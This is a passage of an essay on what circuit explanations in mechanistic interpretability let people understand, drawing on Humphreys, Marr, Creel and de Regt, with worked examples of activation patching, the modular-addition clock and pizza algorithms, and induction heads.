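# What Kind of Understanding Neural-Network Circuit Explanations Give, and to Whom

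## Circuits, opacity and understanding

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than from rules a programmer wrote for the task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use those numbers, and records of what happens inside the network as it runs, to try to work out how it produces its outputs. A typical result is a circuit, which is a set of internal parts and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the aim as turning a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can follow. It is less clear what readers of a circuit study come to understand, or how much of the network that understanding covers. Philosophers were writing about opaque computations, and about understanding,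 well before anyone looked for circuits in language models.

### Inside a transformer

Most circuit studies of language models concern the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. At the end, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each run yields one new token. To write a sentence, the program appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

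Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the values the network computes on a particular input, so they change with each prompt.

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer has two components, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule, which in words, and leaving out a rescaling step, is:

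stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Because the rule only adds, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components added. Researchers can therefore ask how much one component contributed to a result.

An attention module contains several attention heads working in parallel. For each position in the text, a head divides shares that sum to one among that position and the earlier ones, then adds information from each in proportion to its share. Heads are therefore the parts that move information from one word to another. An MLP works on each position separately, transforming the information already there. Researchers have often traced the recall of facts to MLPs.

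### Features and circuits

Many neurons, the individual units in an MLP, respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Because this makes single neurons harder to interpret than early researchers hoped, researchers have shifted their attention to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. Projecting the activation vector onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

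Superposition is a popular explanation for polysemantic neurons. A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents far more than *d* features, their directions have to overlap a little, and each neuron will then help represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons, and the methods that extract readable features can also find such features in networks without superposition.

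A circuit is part of a network's computational graph. Its nodes are features or components such as attention heads and MLPs, and its edges are the flows of information between them. Some circuit studies look for the components behind a behaviour across a set of prompts, while others trace how features combined to produce the output on a single prompt. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically test only whether the parts they have found are sufficient, and don't claim to have found the smallest such set.

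### Ablation and patching

A component may carry information about landmarks whenever a prompt mentions one and still have no effect on the model's answer. Researchers test for an effect by intervening on the component. In an ablation, they replace its activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the model performs.

Ablation is rather imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry the information that the text is in English, that it gives a landmark's location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting an activation may disturb any of this. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching, which replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", the two runs differ only in the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" shows that the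 patched activation carried information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the language.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the choices an experimenter has to make: a clean input on which the behaviour occurs, a corrupted input on which it does not, an internal site to patch, and a measure of the result. The measure is often the difference between the logits of the correct token and a wrong one.

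The direction of the patch also matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with an invented circuit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". No other part of the model affects this completion. The corrupted prompt is a string of random words.

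| Part replaced | Clean value put into the random-word run | Random-word value put into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vector of either word | "Prize" does not return | "Prize" disappears |
| Output of the attention head | "Prize" does not return | "Prize" disappears |
| Output of the neuron | "Prize" returns | "Prize" disappears |

Restoring the head's output has no effect because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring the behaviour back, because the neuron computed that output in the clean run, with both words present. A researcher who patched only from clean to corrupted would therefore report a circuit of one neuron. The report would be correct that the neuron's output is sufficient, but it would leave out most of how the behaviour comes about.

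Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two parts can do a job alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Real models contain backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. They also warn that a patching result supports claims about the model's behaviour only on the kind of prompts used.

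### Why readable weights can stay opaque

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read every weight in it, run it on any input and record every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this access to that of a physicist who could measure and manipulate every atom. They find it paradoxical that researchers can know the parts so completely and still not understand the system.

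The standard term for this predicament is *epistemic opacity*, which comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time *t* exactly when the process has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at *t*. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all such elements.

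Opacity is relative to an agent X and a time *t*. Carlos Zednik concludes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that no system is opaque in itself, only to somebody. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader counts a step as a relevant part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to state. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, traces this relativity to two sources. Individuals differ in what they know and what they want from a system, and whole populations of agents, such as human beings, have limits on how much information they can process. Opacity can also change over time. A network may become less opaque to an engineer after somebody publishes a circuit, even though its weights are the same.

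A person can have all of a network's weights and still face an opaque process, partly because there are so many weights. *Grounds for trust* (2019) reworks Humphreys's definition in terms of the steps of a justification, which an agent must be able both to access and to survey for a process not to be opaque. An agent can access every weight in an open-weight network but has no hope of surveying them all. Reading a model with 70 billion weights, a common size, would take over two thousand years at one weight a second.

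Reading faster would not help much, though. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. A network's individual weights pose the same problem. On Zednik's reading, an element is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output, and a single weight seldom explains either to anyone. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that in older machine-learning systems, scientists built the features by hand and could check them against the standards of their discipline. A deep network constructs its own features, so researchers have to discover them before they can cite them.

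Circuit studies supply candidates for these missing elements. They almost never remove opacity as Humphreys defines it, since one unknown relevant element is enough to preserve it. But he allows that one could also define partial opacity, which is more useful for judging these studies. Greif separates not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what it represents, and circuit studies may leave the second kind of opacity untouched. Someone could trace every step through a circuit and still be unsure what one of its features represents.

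### Marr's levels

Which elements are relevant also depends on the sort of explanation a person wants. David Marr, who studied vision, developed his account of this after being disappointed by research on single cells. Physiologists had found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark moving objects, and later what seemed to be "hand-detectors" in the visual cortex. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) complained that finding a hand-detector did not enable anyone to program one. Researchers learned that such a cell existed, but not why it should or how other cells could produce its response. The same complaint applies to any study that only labels a feature.

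Marr proposed that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, and he illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

- **Computational theory** covers what the device computes and why. The register adds. Addition is appropriate because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition.
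- **Representation and algorithm** covers how the device does it. The register might use Arabic numerals, add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. With binary or Roman numerals the procedure would be different, though the sums would not.
- **Hardware implementation** covers the physical realisation. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors.

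The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one is not enough to know the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the weights, the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them at the level of implementation, where researchers already know nearly everything. Researchers do not know the algorithm or why it suits the task. A good circuit explanation connects levels by identifying which step of an algorithm a particular head in a particular layer carries out. A patching experiment can locate a component without revealing which step it carries out, as the lone neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example shows.

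### Having an explanation and understanding

Understanding belongs to a person, even when the explanation is in a published paper or a diagram. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations vehicles for understanding, and hold that a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. A student has an explanation but no understanding if they can recite the "Nobel Peace" circuit from memory without a mistake but have no idea what would happen if one replaced "Peace" with another word.

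Philosophers disagree about what grasping adds. One view, which Grimm traces at least to Aristotle in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, is that a person who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it occurred by learning its cause. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, but allows that grasping may be a different mental act from the one that often accompanies knowing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig separates understanding from knowledge more sharply and argues that understanding has a distinctive value that knowledge lacks.

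Kvanvig also separates understanding why something is so from understanding a subject matter, which philosophers call objectual understanding. His examples, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, include understanding the presidency and understanding politics. He holds that this kind of understanding cannot be reduced to explanatory terms. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, replies that Kvanvig has not established this, and proposes a way to do it. The disagreement matters for circuits because, if Khalifa is right, a person might come to understand a whole network by collecting enough good explanations of what it does. On Kvanvig's view, they could explain many of its behaviours and still not understand the network.

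A single finding may fall far short of an understanding of the subject. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, one student gave a model a series of word pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Using a tool that converts intermediate activations into words, the student found that "steward" ranked high in several middle layers before the model produced a different answer. The observation was suggestive, but it came from one prompt, and the student was rightly "not sure" how to draw conclusions from it about the model's general behaviour.

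The same team later built a browser tool that lets people without a research background patch activations by dragging them from one prompt to another. They compared it with an existing teaching tool in a trial with 61 non-experts. The test of what participants had learned was inconclusive, so the trial does not establish what people come to understand by using such a tool.

Circuit explanations therefore raise two questions, whose answers can differ between studies. The first is what the explanation lets a person understand, which could be a single output, a behaviour across many prompts, an algorithm or the whole network. Kathleen Creel's three kinds of transparency and Henk de Regt's theory of scientific understanding bear on this question. The second is who that person is, because, as Zednik emphasises, the researcher who found the circuit, the auditor who has to rely on it and the patient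 whose diagnosis the network produced may need different things explained.

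## Modular addition: knowing a network's algorithm

Someone who asks how a program works may want to know its algorithm, how its code implements that algorithm, or what happened on a particular run. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* treats these as three kinds of transparency. She sets aside opacity that comes from company secrets or a user's lack of training, and concentrates on systems that are opaque even to the skilled people who build and use them. She claims that people generally do not know the algorithms of deep neural networks. A small network that learned to add is a good test of that claim, because researchers use it as a standard case for working out what a network computes.

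### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a program as a whole carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Creel uses climate models, an example she takes from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, to show how this knowledge can be lost. These models grow as scientists attach sub-models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the sub-models run together, programmers add kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical motivation. Because of these kludges, the code may carry out a different algorithm from the one on paper.

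Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. It requires understanding how the parts of the code produce the result, not just being able to read them. Creel's example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project whose scientists implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found previously unknown coding errors. The scientists knew what both packages were supposed to calculate, and the errors were in how the code did it.

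Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran in one instance, including the hardware and data it used. For example, cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes. A scientist who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss the resulting errors. Skewed data can cause similar problems, as in Creel's example of software that predicts reoffending from arrest records in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race.

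According to Creel, a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in different languages and arrange its parts differently, so knowing the algorithm does not tell a person how a particular program implements it. A person can also follow a program line by line without seeing what algorithm the lines implement. Creel disagrees on this point with Humphreys, who expected that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also make the algorithm explicit.

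The second half of Creel's argument is less secure than the first. If structural transparency means knowing how the code realises an algorithm, having it in full seems to require knowing the algorithm. She describes Humphreys's step-by-step knowledge as only "a partial form of structural transparency". The independence claim works if partial knowledge counts, and people usually have only partial knowledge.

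Deep networks fit this pattern. An engineer with the weights could work out how a network will classify an image. But in all but the smallest networks, Creel writes, the engineer would not know "without further analysis" why the classification succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. The engineer knows the training algorithm, because people wrote it, but not the algorithm the network learned, so Creel concludes that functional transparency is missing. Her two qualifications leave room for circuit research, which is a kind of further analysis and has had its clearest successes on very small networks.

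### A network that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. At first it did well only on the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

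Anyone could tell from the outputs what the trained network computed, but not how, because a stored table of 12,769 answers would have produced the same outputs. Nanda and colleagues claim that the network uses the following procedure.

1. **Turn the numbers into angles.** Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced around a circle. The network represents *a* by the cosine and sine of its angle *A*, and *b* by those of its angle *B*. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency *k*, counting from 0 to 113 takes one around the circle *k* times, so *A* = 2π*ka*/113.
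2. **Add the angles.** The attention heads and the MLP combine the cosines and sines according to two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*
   sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*
3. **Score every possible answer.** For each candidate *c*, with angle *C*, the network computes cos(*A* + *B* − *C*). This equals 1 if *c* is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
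4. **Add up the scores** from all the frequencies. The candidate with the highest total is the output.

Subtracting 113 needs no step of its own, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the start.

A smaller modulus makes the procedure easy to check by hand. Modulo 5, the numbers sit 72° apart at frequency 1. To add 3 and 4, place them at 216° and 288°. The cosine and sine of 3's angle are −0.81 and −0.59, and those of 4's angle are 0.31 and −0.95. The identities then give:

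cos(*A* + *B*) = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

sin(*A* + *B*) = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59

The angle with this cosine and sine is 144°, which is where 2 sits. That is correct, since 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves 2 after subtracting 5. Doing the same at frequency 2, where neighbouring numbers are 144° apart, and scoring all five candidates gives this table:

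| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer already scores highest at frequency 1, but adding the second frequency increases its lead because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. With 113 numbers, a single frequency separates the candidates much less clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. Nanda and colleagues' network combines the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

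### The evidence

These steps give the right sums, but the network could be using a different method. Nanda and colleagues first looked at its weights. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and shows how strong each frequency is. Applying it to the network's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, they found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength. Later parts of the network made substantial use of five of them. The weights from the MLP to the output scores are almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

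The activations also fit this algorithm. If the network adds angles as in step 2, the cosine and sine of *A* + *B* should be present in the MLP. The researchers measured the MLP's activations along the ten directions given by the output weights and found that these quantities explain between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance there. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula in the waves of one frequency. A formula with five terms explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer.

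Nanda and colleagues then used ablations to test whether the network depends on this structure. They measured the effect by the network's loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to correct answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else in the scores reduced it by 70 per cent. When they replaced the 433 neurons' values with those their formulas predicted, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations made the network perform worse than random guessing.

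This is unusually strong evidence, especially the ablations, but the explanation does not fully match the network. The formulas do not account well for the other 79 neurons. The analysis also ignores a direct path around the MLP, which affects the loss slightly but not the accuracy. Removing the rest of the network's output improves the network's performance, so the four steps describe a somewhat better adder than the trained network.

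Knowing the algorithm let the researchers measure how much the network relied on the five frequencies at every stage of training. They found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on both old and new pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The researchers still could not predict when this improvement would happen. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the study as a case where interpretability explains how a network learns an algorithm as well as which one it has learned.

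By Creel's definition, this is functional transparency. The case also supports her claim that functional transparency can exist without the other kinds. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Someone who knows only the four steps therefore knows the algorithm of all five networks without knowing which frequencies or neurons any of them uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies a simpler network without attention, traces the frequencies a network ends up with to its random starting weights. One would need a record of a network's training run to find out why it came to use frequency 14.

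### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) call the procedure above the clock algorithm and ask whether networks that learn modular addition always arrive at it. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, including a standard transformer and one in which they fixed the attention so that every head treated all positions equally. Fixing the attention matters because the clock algorithm has to multiply cosines and sines of the two inputs, and attention is the part of the network best suited to multiplying.

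The network with fixed attention added just as accurately, but Zhong and colleagues argue that it used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza. It puts the numbers on a circle as before but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. In the modulo 5 example, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies at 252°, 0.81 from the centre. The other two pairs that add up to 2 both have midpoints at 72°. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1 from the centre, and that of 0 and 2 is 0.31 from it. All three midpoints are on one straight line through the centre, since 72° and 252° are opposite directions. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

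The network can treat opposite directions alike just by taking absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. The difference |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, so computing it roughly doubles the angle. Doubling either 72° or 252° gives 144°, the position of 2.

The pizza algorithm works less well when the two inputs sit almost opposite each other, because their midpoint then falls near the centre, where all the lines meet. Its scores should therefore depend on the distance between the inputs, whereas the clock's should not. The score of the correct answer did depend strongly on this distance in the network with fixed attention, and mostly did not in the standard transformer. When the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent, but the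 network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right. The full network uses several circles, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two designs. Networks switched from pizza to clock fairly sharply as attention increased, and some may have used both at once on different circles. Many used neither in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in circles closely enough to pass the researchers' strict test. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. The researchers left those networks for later work, so a reader of the study knows that most of the trained networks add correctly but doesn't know how they do it.

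### One algorithm or several?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks, one of each, and examined all the MLP neurons of one frequency together rather than one at a time. In both networks, the values entering these neurons formed a flat disc, the shape expected from the pizza, whereas the clock should have produced a ring. They found the same similarity between the two designs in hundreds of newly trained networks. They also proved that the clock cannot arise if each neuron simply adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and the network treats the two inputs symmetrically. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

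If they are right, step 2 of the procedure needs revising. The network would first add waves, and the effect of multiplying them would come from the MLP's neurons, which cut off negative values. This is consistent with some of Nanda and colleagues' measurements, because they fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, after the cut-off, while the later work looked at the inputs. But Nanda and colleagues also reported that two attention heads multiply waves, which conflicts with the later account of where in the network the multiplication happens. The later experiments used modulus 59, and nobody in this exchange re-examined the original network. A shared disc also doesn't obviously explain the large difference Zhong and colleagues found in how the two networks' scores depend on the distance between the inputs.

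In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an overlapping team (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that all these networks follow one template, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, one can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one number from 0 to 90 that fits both results. If the results are 3 modulo 7 and 10 modulo 13, the answer is 10. The numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 7, such as 3, 10 and 17, form a set called a coset, and the answer is the number shared by a coset for 7 and a coset for 13.

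A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each neuron is active only when the answer is in its set, and combining several frequencies narrows the possibilities to one number. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm, just as two programs can run the same search but store their data differently.

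Which of these views is right depends partly on what counts as the same algorithm. Matching inputs and outputs cannot be enough, or a table of stored answers would be the same algorithm as the clock. Requiring every detail to match is too strict, since Nanda and colleagues' five networks would then have five algorithms. Creel describes an algorithm as an abstract mathematical object that many programs can implement, but she gives no rule for when two programs implement the same one.

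It is more useful to compare these descriptions by what a person could predict from each. From the template, a person could predict that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed for several designs. Predicting which sums a network will be least confident about requires the more detailed pizza description. The four steps, with the five frequencies and their strengths filled in, are nearly enough to predict individual scores. These descriptions can all be true of one network, so functional transparency comes in degrees, and a claim to have it means little unless we know how detailed the description is.

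Creel's standard is fairly generous. She counts LIME, a tool that explains single decisions of a classifier, as giving a type of functional transparency. If a classifier diagnoses flu, LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's decisions about similar cases and lists the symptoms that mattered most, though the classifier never uses that model. Every description of the adding networks is closer to what those networks do than LIME's model is to what the classifier does.

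### Networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of things that can be combined in pairs and whose combinations can be undone. The ways of shuffling five cards form another group, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda point out in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the Fourier transforms behind the clock are specific to modular addition, and they looked for an algorithm that would cover other groups.

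Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of a circle. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn such matrices for shuffles too and, in effect, multiply them. In *Grokking group multiplication with cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and, as McCracken and colleagues recount it, found that the circuits relied on cosets instead. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. McCracken and colleagues regard this finding as refuting the claim that networks use the matrix algorithm for every group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) have since worked towards a unified explanation of group-operation networks that one can verify by proof.

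This dispute is more troubling for functional transparency than the one over the clock and the pizza, because two teams studied the same kind of network, trained in the same way, and described different algorithms. In the earlier dispute, researchers first compared networks of different designs and later argued over how much the difference mattered. If Stander and colleagues are right, careful researchers can mistakenly believe they have found a network's algorithm, even when the network is tiny and mathematicians understand its task completely. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will turn up in networks trained on any group. They tested this only for modular addition, relying on Stander and colleagues for shuffles, and say the groups in between remain unexplored.

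### Did the mathematics have to come first?

The success may be due to the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that waves suit modular addition because adding a fixed number to the input only multiplies each wave by a constant, so a few shared waves can replace a whole table of sums. A network need not follow the textbook formula, but the formula gives researchers a list of ingredients to look for, and more recent studies have also found them. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), every neuron of a network trained on a generalised form of modular addition ended up with a single frequency. *Assign and Add* (2026) matches a neuron from a model trained on more complicated arithmetic almost perfectly to a wave that theory had predicted. When networks did not arrange their numbers in circles, however, Zhong and colleagues had no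 familiar mathematics to compare them with and did not explain them.

Still, the researchers did not know the algorithms in advance. Nobody had described the pizza algorithm before Zhong and colleagues found it, although it uses only school trigonometry. McCracken and colleagues at first expected networks to use the Chinese remainder theorem exactly whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Instead, the networks often learned just one frequency that divided the modulus, along with others that did not, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. The team invented the concept of approximate cosets to describe what they saw.

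The case therefore suggests that people need a good theory of the task, which gives them concepts to adapt when the obvious hypothesis fails. It does not show that they can recognise only algorithms they already know. Even with such a theory, McCracken and colleagues cannot explain their finding that letting a one-layer network learn its own embeddings cuts the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a handful. Nobody has a theory of how to continue an English sentence that is as complete as the one for modular addition, so researchers who study language models have had to develop many of their concepts from the networks themselves.

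## Induction heads: concepts that make transformers intelligible

Much of researchers' vocabulary for language models describes attention heads. The best-known term is "induction head", a head that works with one in an earlier layer to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. For example, after somebody's full name has appeared once, such a pair lets the model complete it the next time. People trained in this vocabulary can predict things about a transformer that they could not predict from its weights alone. Henk de Regt's theory of scientific understanding holds that understanding requires that kind of skill.

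### De Regt's theory

De Regt set out the theory in a 2017 book that draws mainly on the history of physics. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates the theory and compares it with practice in nine fields. By De Regt's criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent.

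Intelligibility, in the technical sense used here, is the value scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that help them use it, such as being easy to visualise. Which qualities help depends on the scientists' skills and background knowledge, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another. De Regt thinks understanding requires intelligibility because explanations usually come from models, and models don't follow automatically from a theory. Scientists have to decide what to idealise and what to leave out, and only those who can work with the theory will decide well.

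One of his examples, from work with Dennis Dieks, is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as molecules flying around a container and bouncing off its walls. If someone heats the container, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. If someone squeezes the gas into a smaller container at the same temperature, the molecules travel less far between walls, so they hit them more often and the pressure rises, which is Boyle's law in qualitative form. As Ducheyne recounts in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, de Regt and Dieks hold that such reasoning comes before the detailed calculations and guides them.

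This example also illustrates de Regt's test for intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. A theory can fail this test and still be intelligible, because scientists may be able to use it in some other way. The test makes intelligibility more than a matter of taste, since one can check whether people recognise the consequences.

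Lord Kelvin thought that the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory showed that this can't be a general rule, but de Regt argues in *Kelvin's dictum revived* that mechanical models still give understanding where they let people see how the parts produce the behaviour. He doesn't require such models to be true, and *Scientific understanding* (2015) makes intelligibility, rather than truth, the crucial condition for understanding.

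Interpretability researchers have no theory of language models comparable to the kinetic theory. De Regt and colleagues found a similar situation in neuroscience, where researchers build many models but have almost no fundamental theories. They therefore suggest replacing "theory" in the criterion with "representation", so that an intelligible model of one particular system could satisfy it. The criterion can then apply to a description of a transformer in terms of its heads.

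### The attention-head toolkit

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave such a description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They worked mostly with very small transformers that had attention heads but no MLPs.

They treat the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Heads don't communicate directly, but whatever an early head adds to the stream stays available to later heads unless another component cancels it. The stream is also much wider than any one head. In a small model whose stream has 768 numbers at each position, a head typically works with only 64, so different heads can use different directions without interfering much.

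Elhage and colleagues then split each head into two parts. The query-key circuit, or QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The output-value circuit, or OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. Leaving out a scaling step, the head at position *i* works as follows:

score(*i*, *j*) = *x*(*i*) · QK *x*(*j*)

output(*i*) = sum over *j* of share(*i*, *j*) × OV *x*(*j*)

*x*(*i*) is the stream at position *i*, *j* runs over that position and the earlier ones, and QK and OV are matrices fixed by training. The head computes the shares by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Because QK and OV are separate, the information a head uses to select a position can differ from the information it copies from there.

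A head can also use the output of a head in an earlier layer, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. That output can enter the later head's calculation in three places. In query composition, it changes *x*(*i*) in the score, which affects which positions the later head attends to. In key composition, it changes *x*(*j*) in the score, which affects how much attention position *j* receives. In value composition, it changes what the later head copies.

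### Completing a repeated name

Suppose a two-layer model of this kind receives the text "Anna Velk phoned and Anna", with each word as one token. The surname is invented, so the model can't have memorised it in training. An induction head can still produce "Velk" by using the output of a first-layer head that always attends to the previous token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
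| Token | Anna | Velk | phoned | and | Anna |
| What the first-layer head adds | nothing useful | "after Anna" | "after Velk" | "after phoned" | "after and" |
| Score from position 5 in the induction head | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.002 | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

1. **The first-layer head labels each position with the token before it.** At position 2, it copies information about "Anna" into the stream, in a different direction from the one used for a position's own token. The stream there now represents both "Velk" and "after Anna".
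2. **The induction head compares position 5 with every position so far.** Its QK circuit gives a high score when the current token matches a position's "after" label. The current token is "Anna", so only position 2 matches. This is key composition, because the first head has changed what position 2 offers for matching.
3. **The scores become shares.** With an illustrative score of 6 for the match and 0 for the rest, the exponentials are about 403 and 1. Position 2 gets 403/407 of the attention, or 99 per cent.
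4. **The OV circuit copies the token.** It takes "Velk", not the label, from position 2 and raises the logit of "Velk" as the next word.

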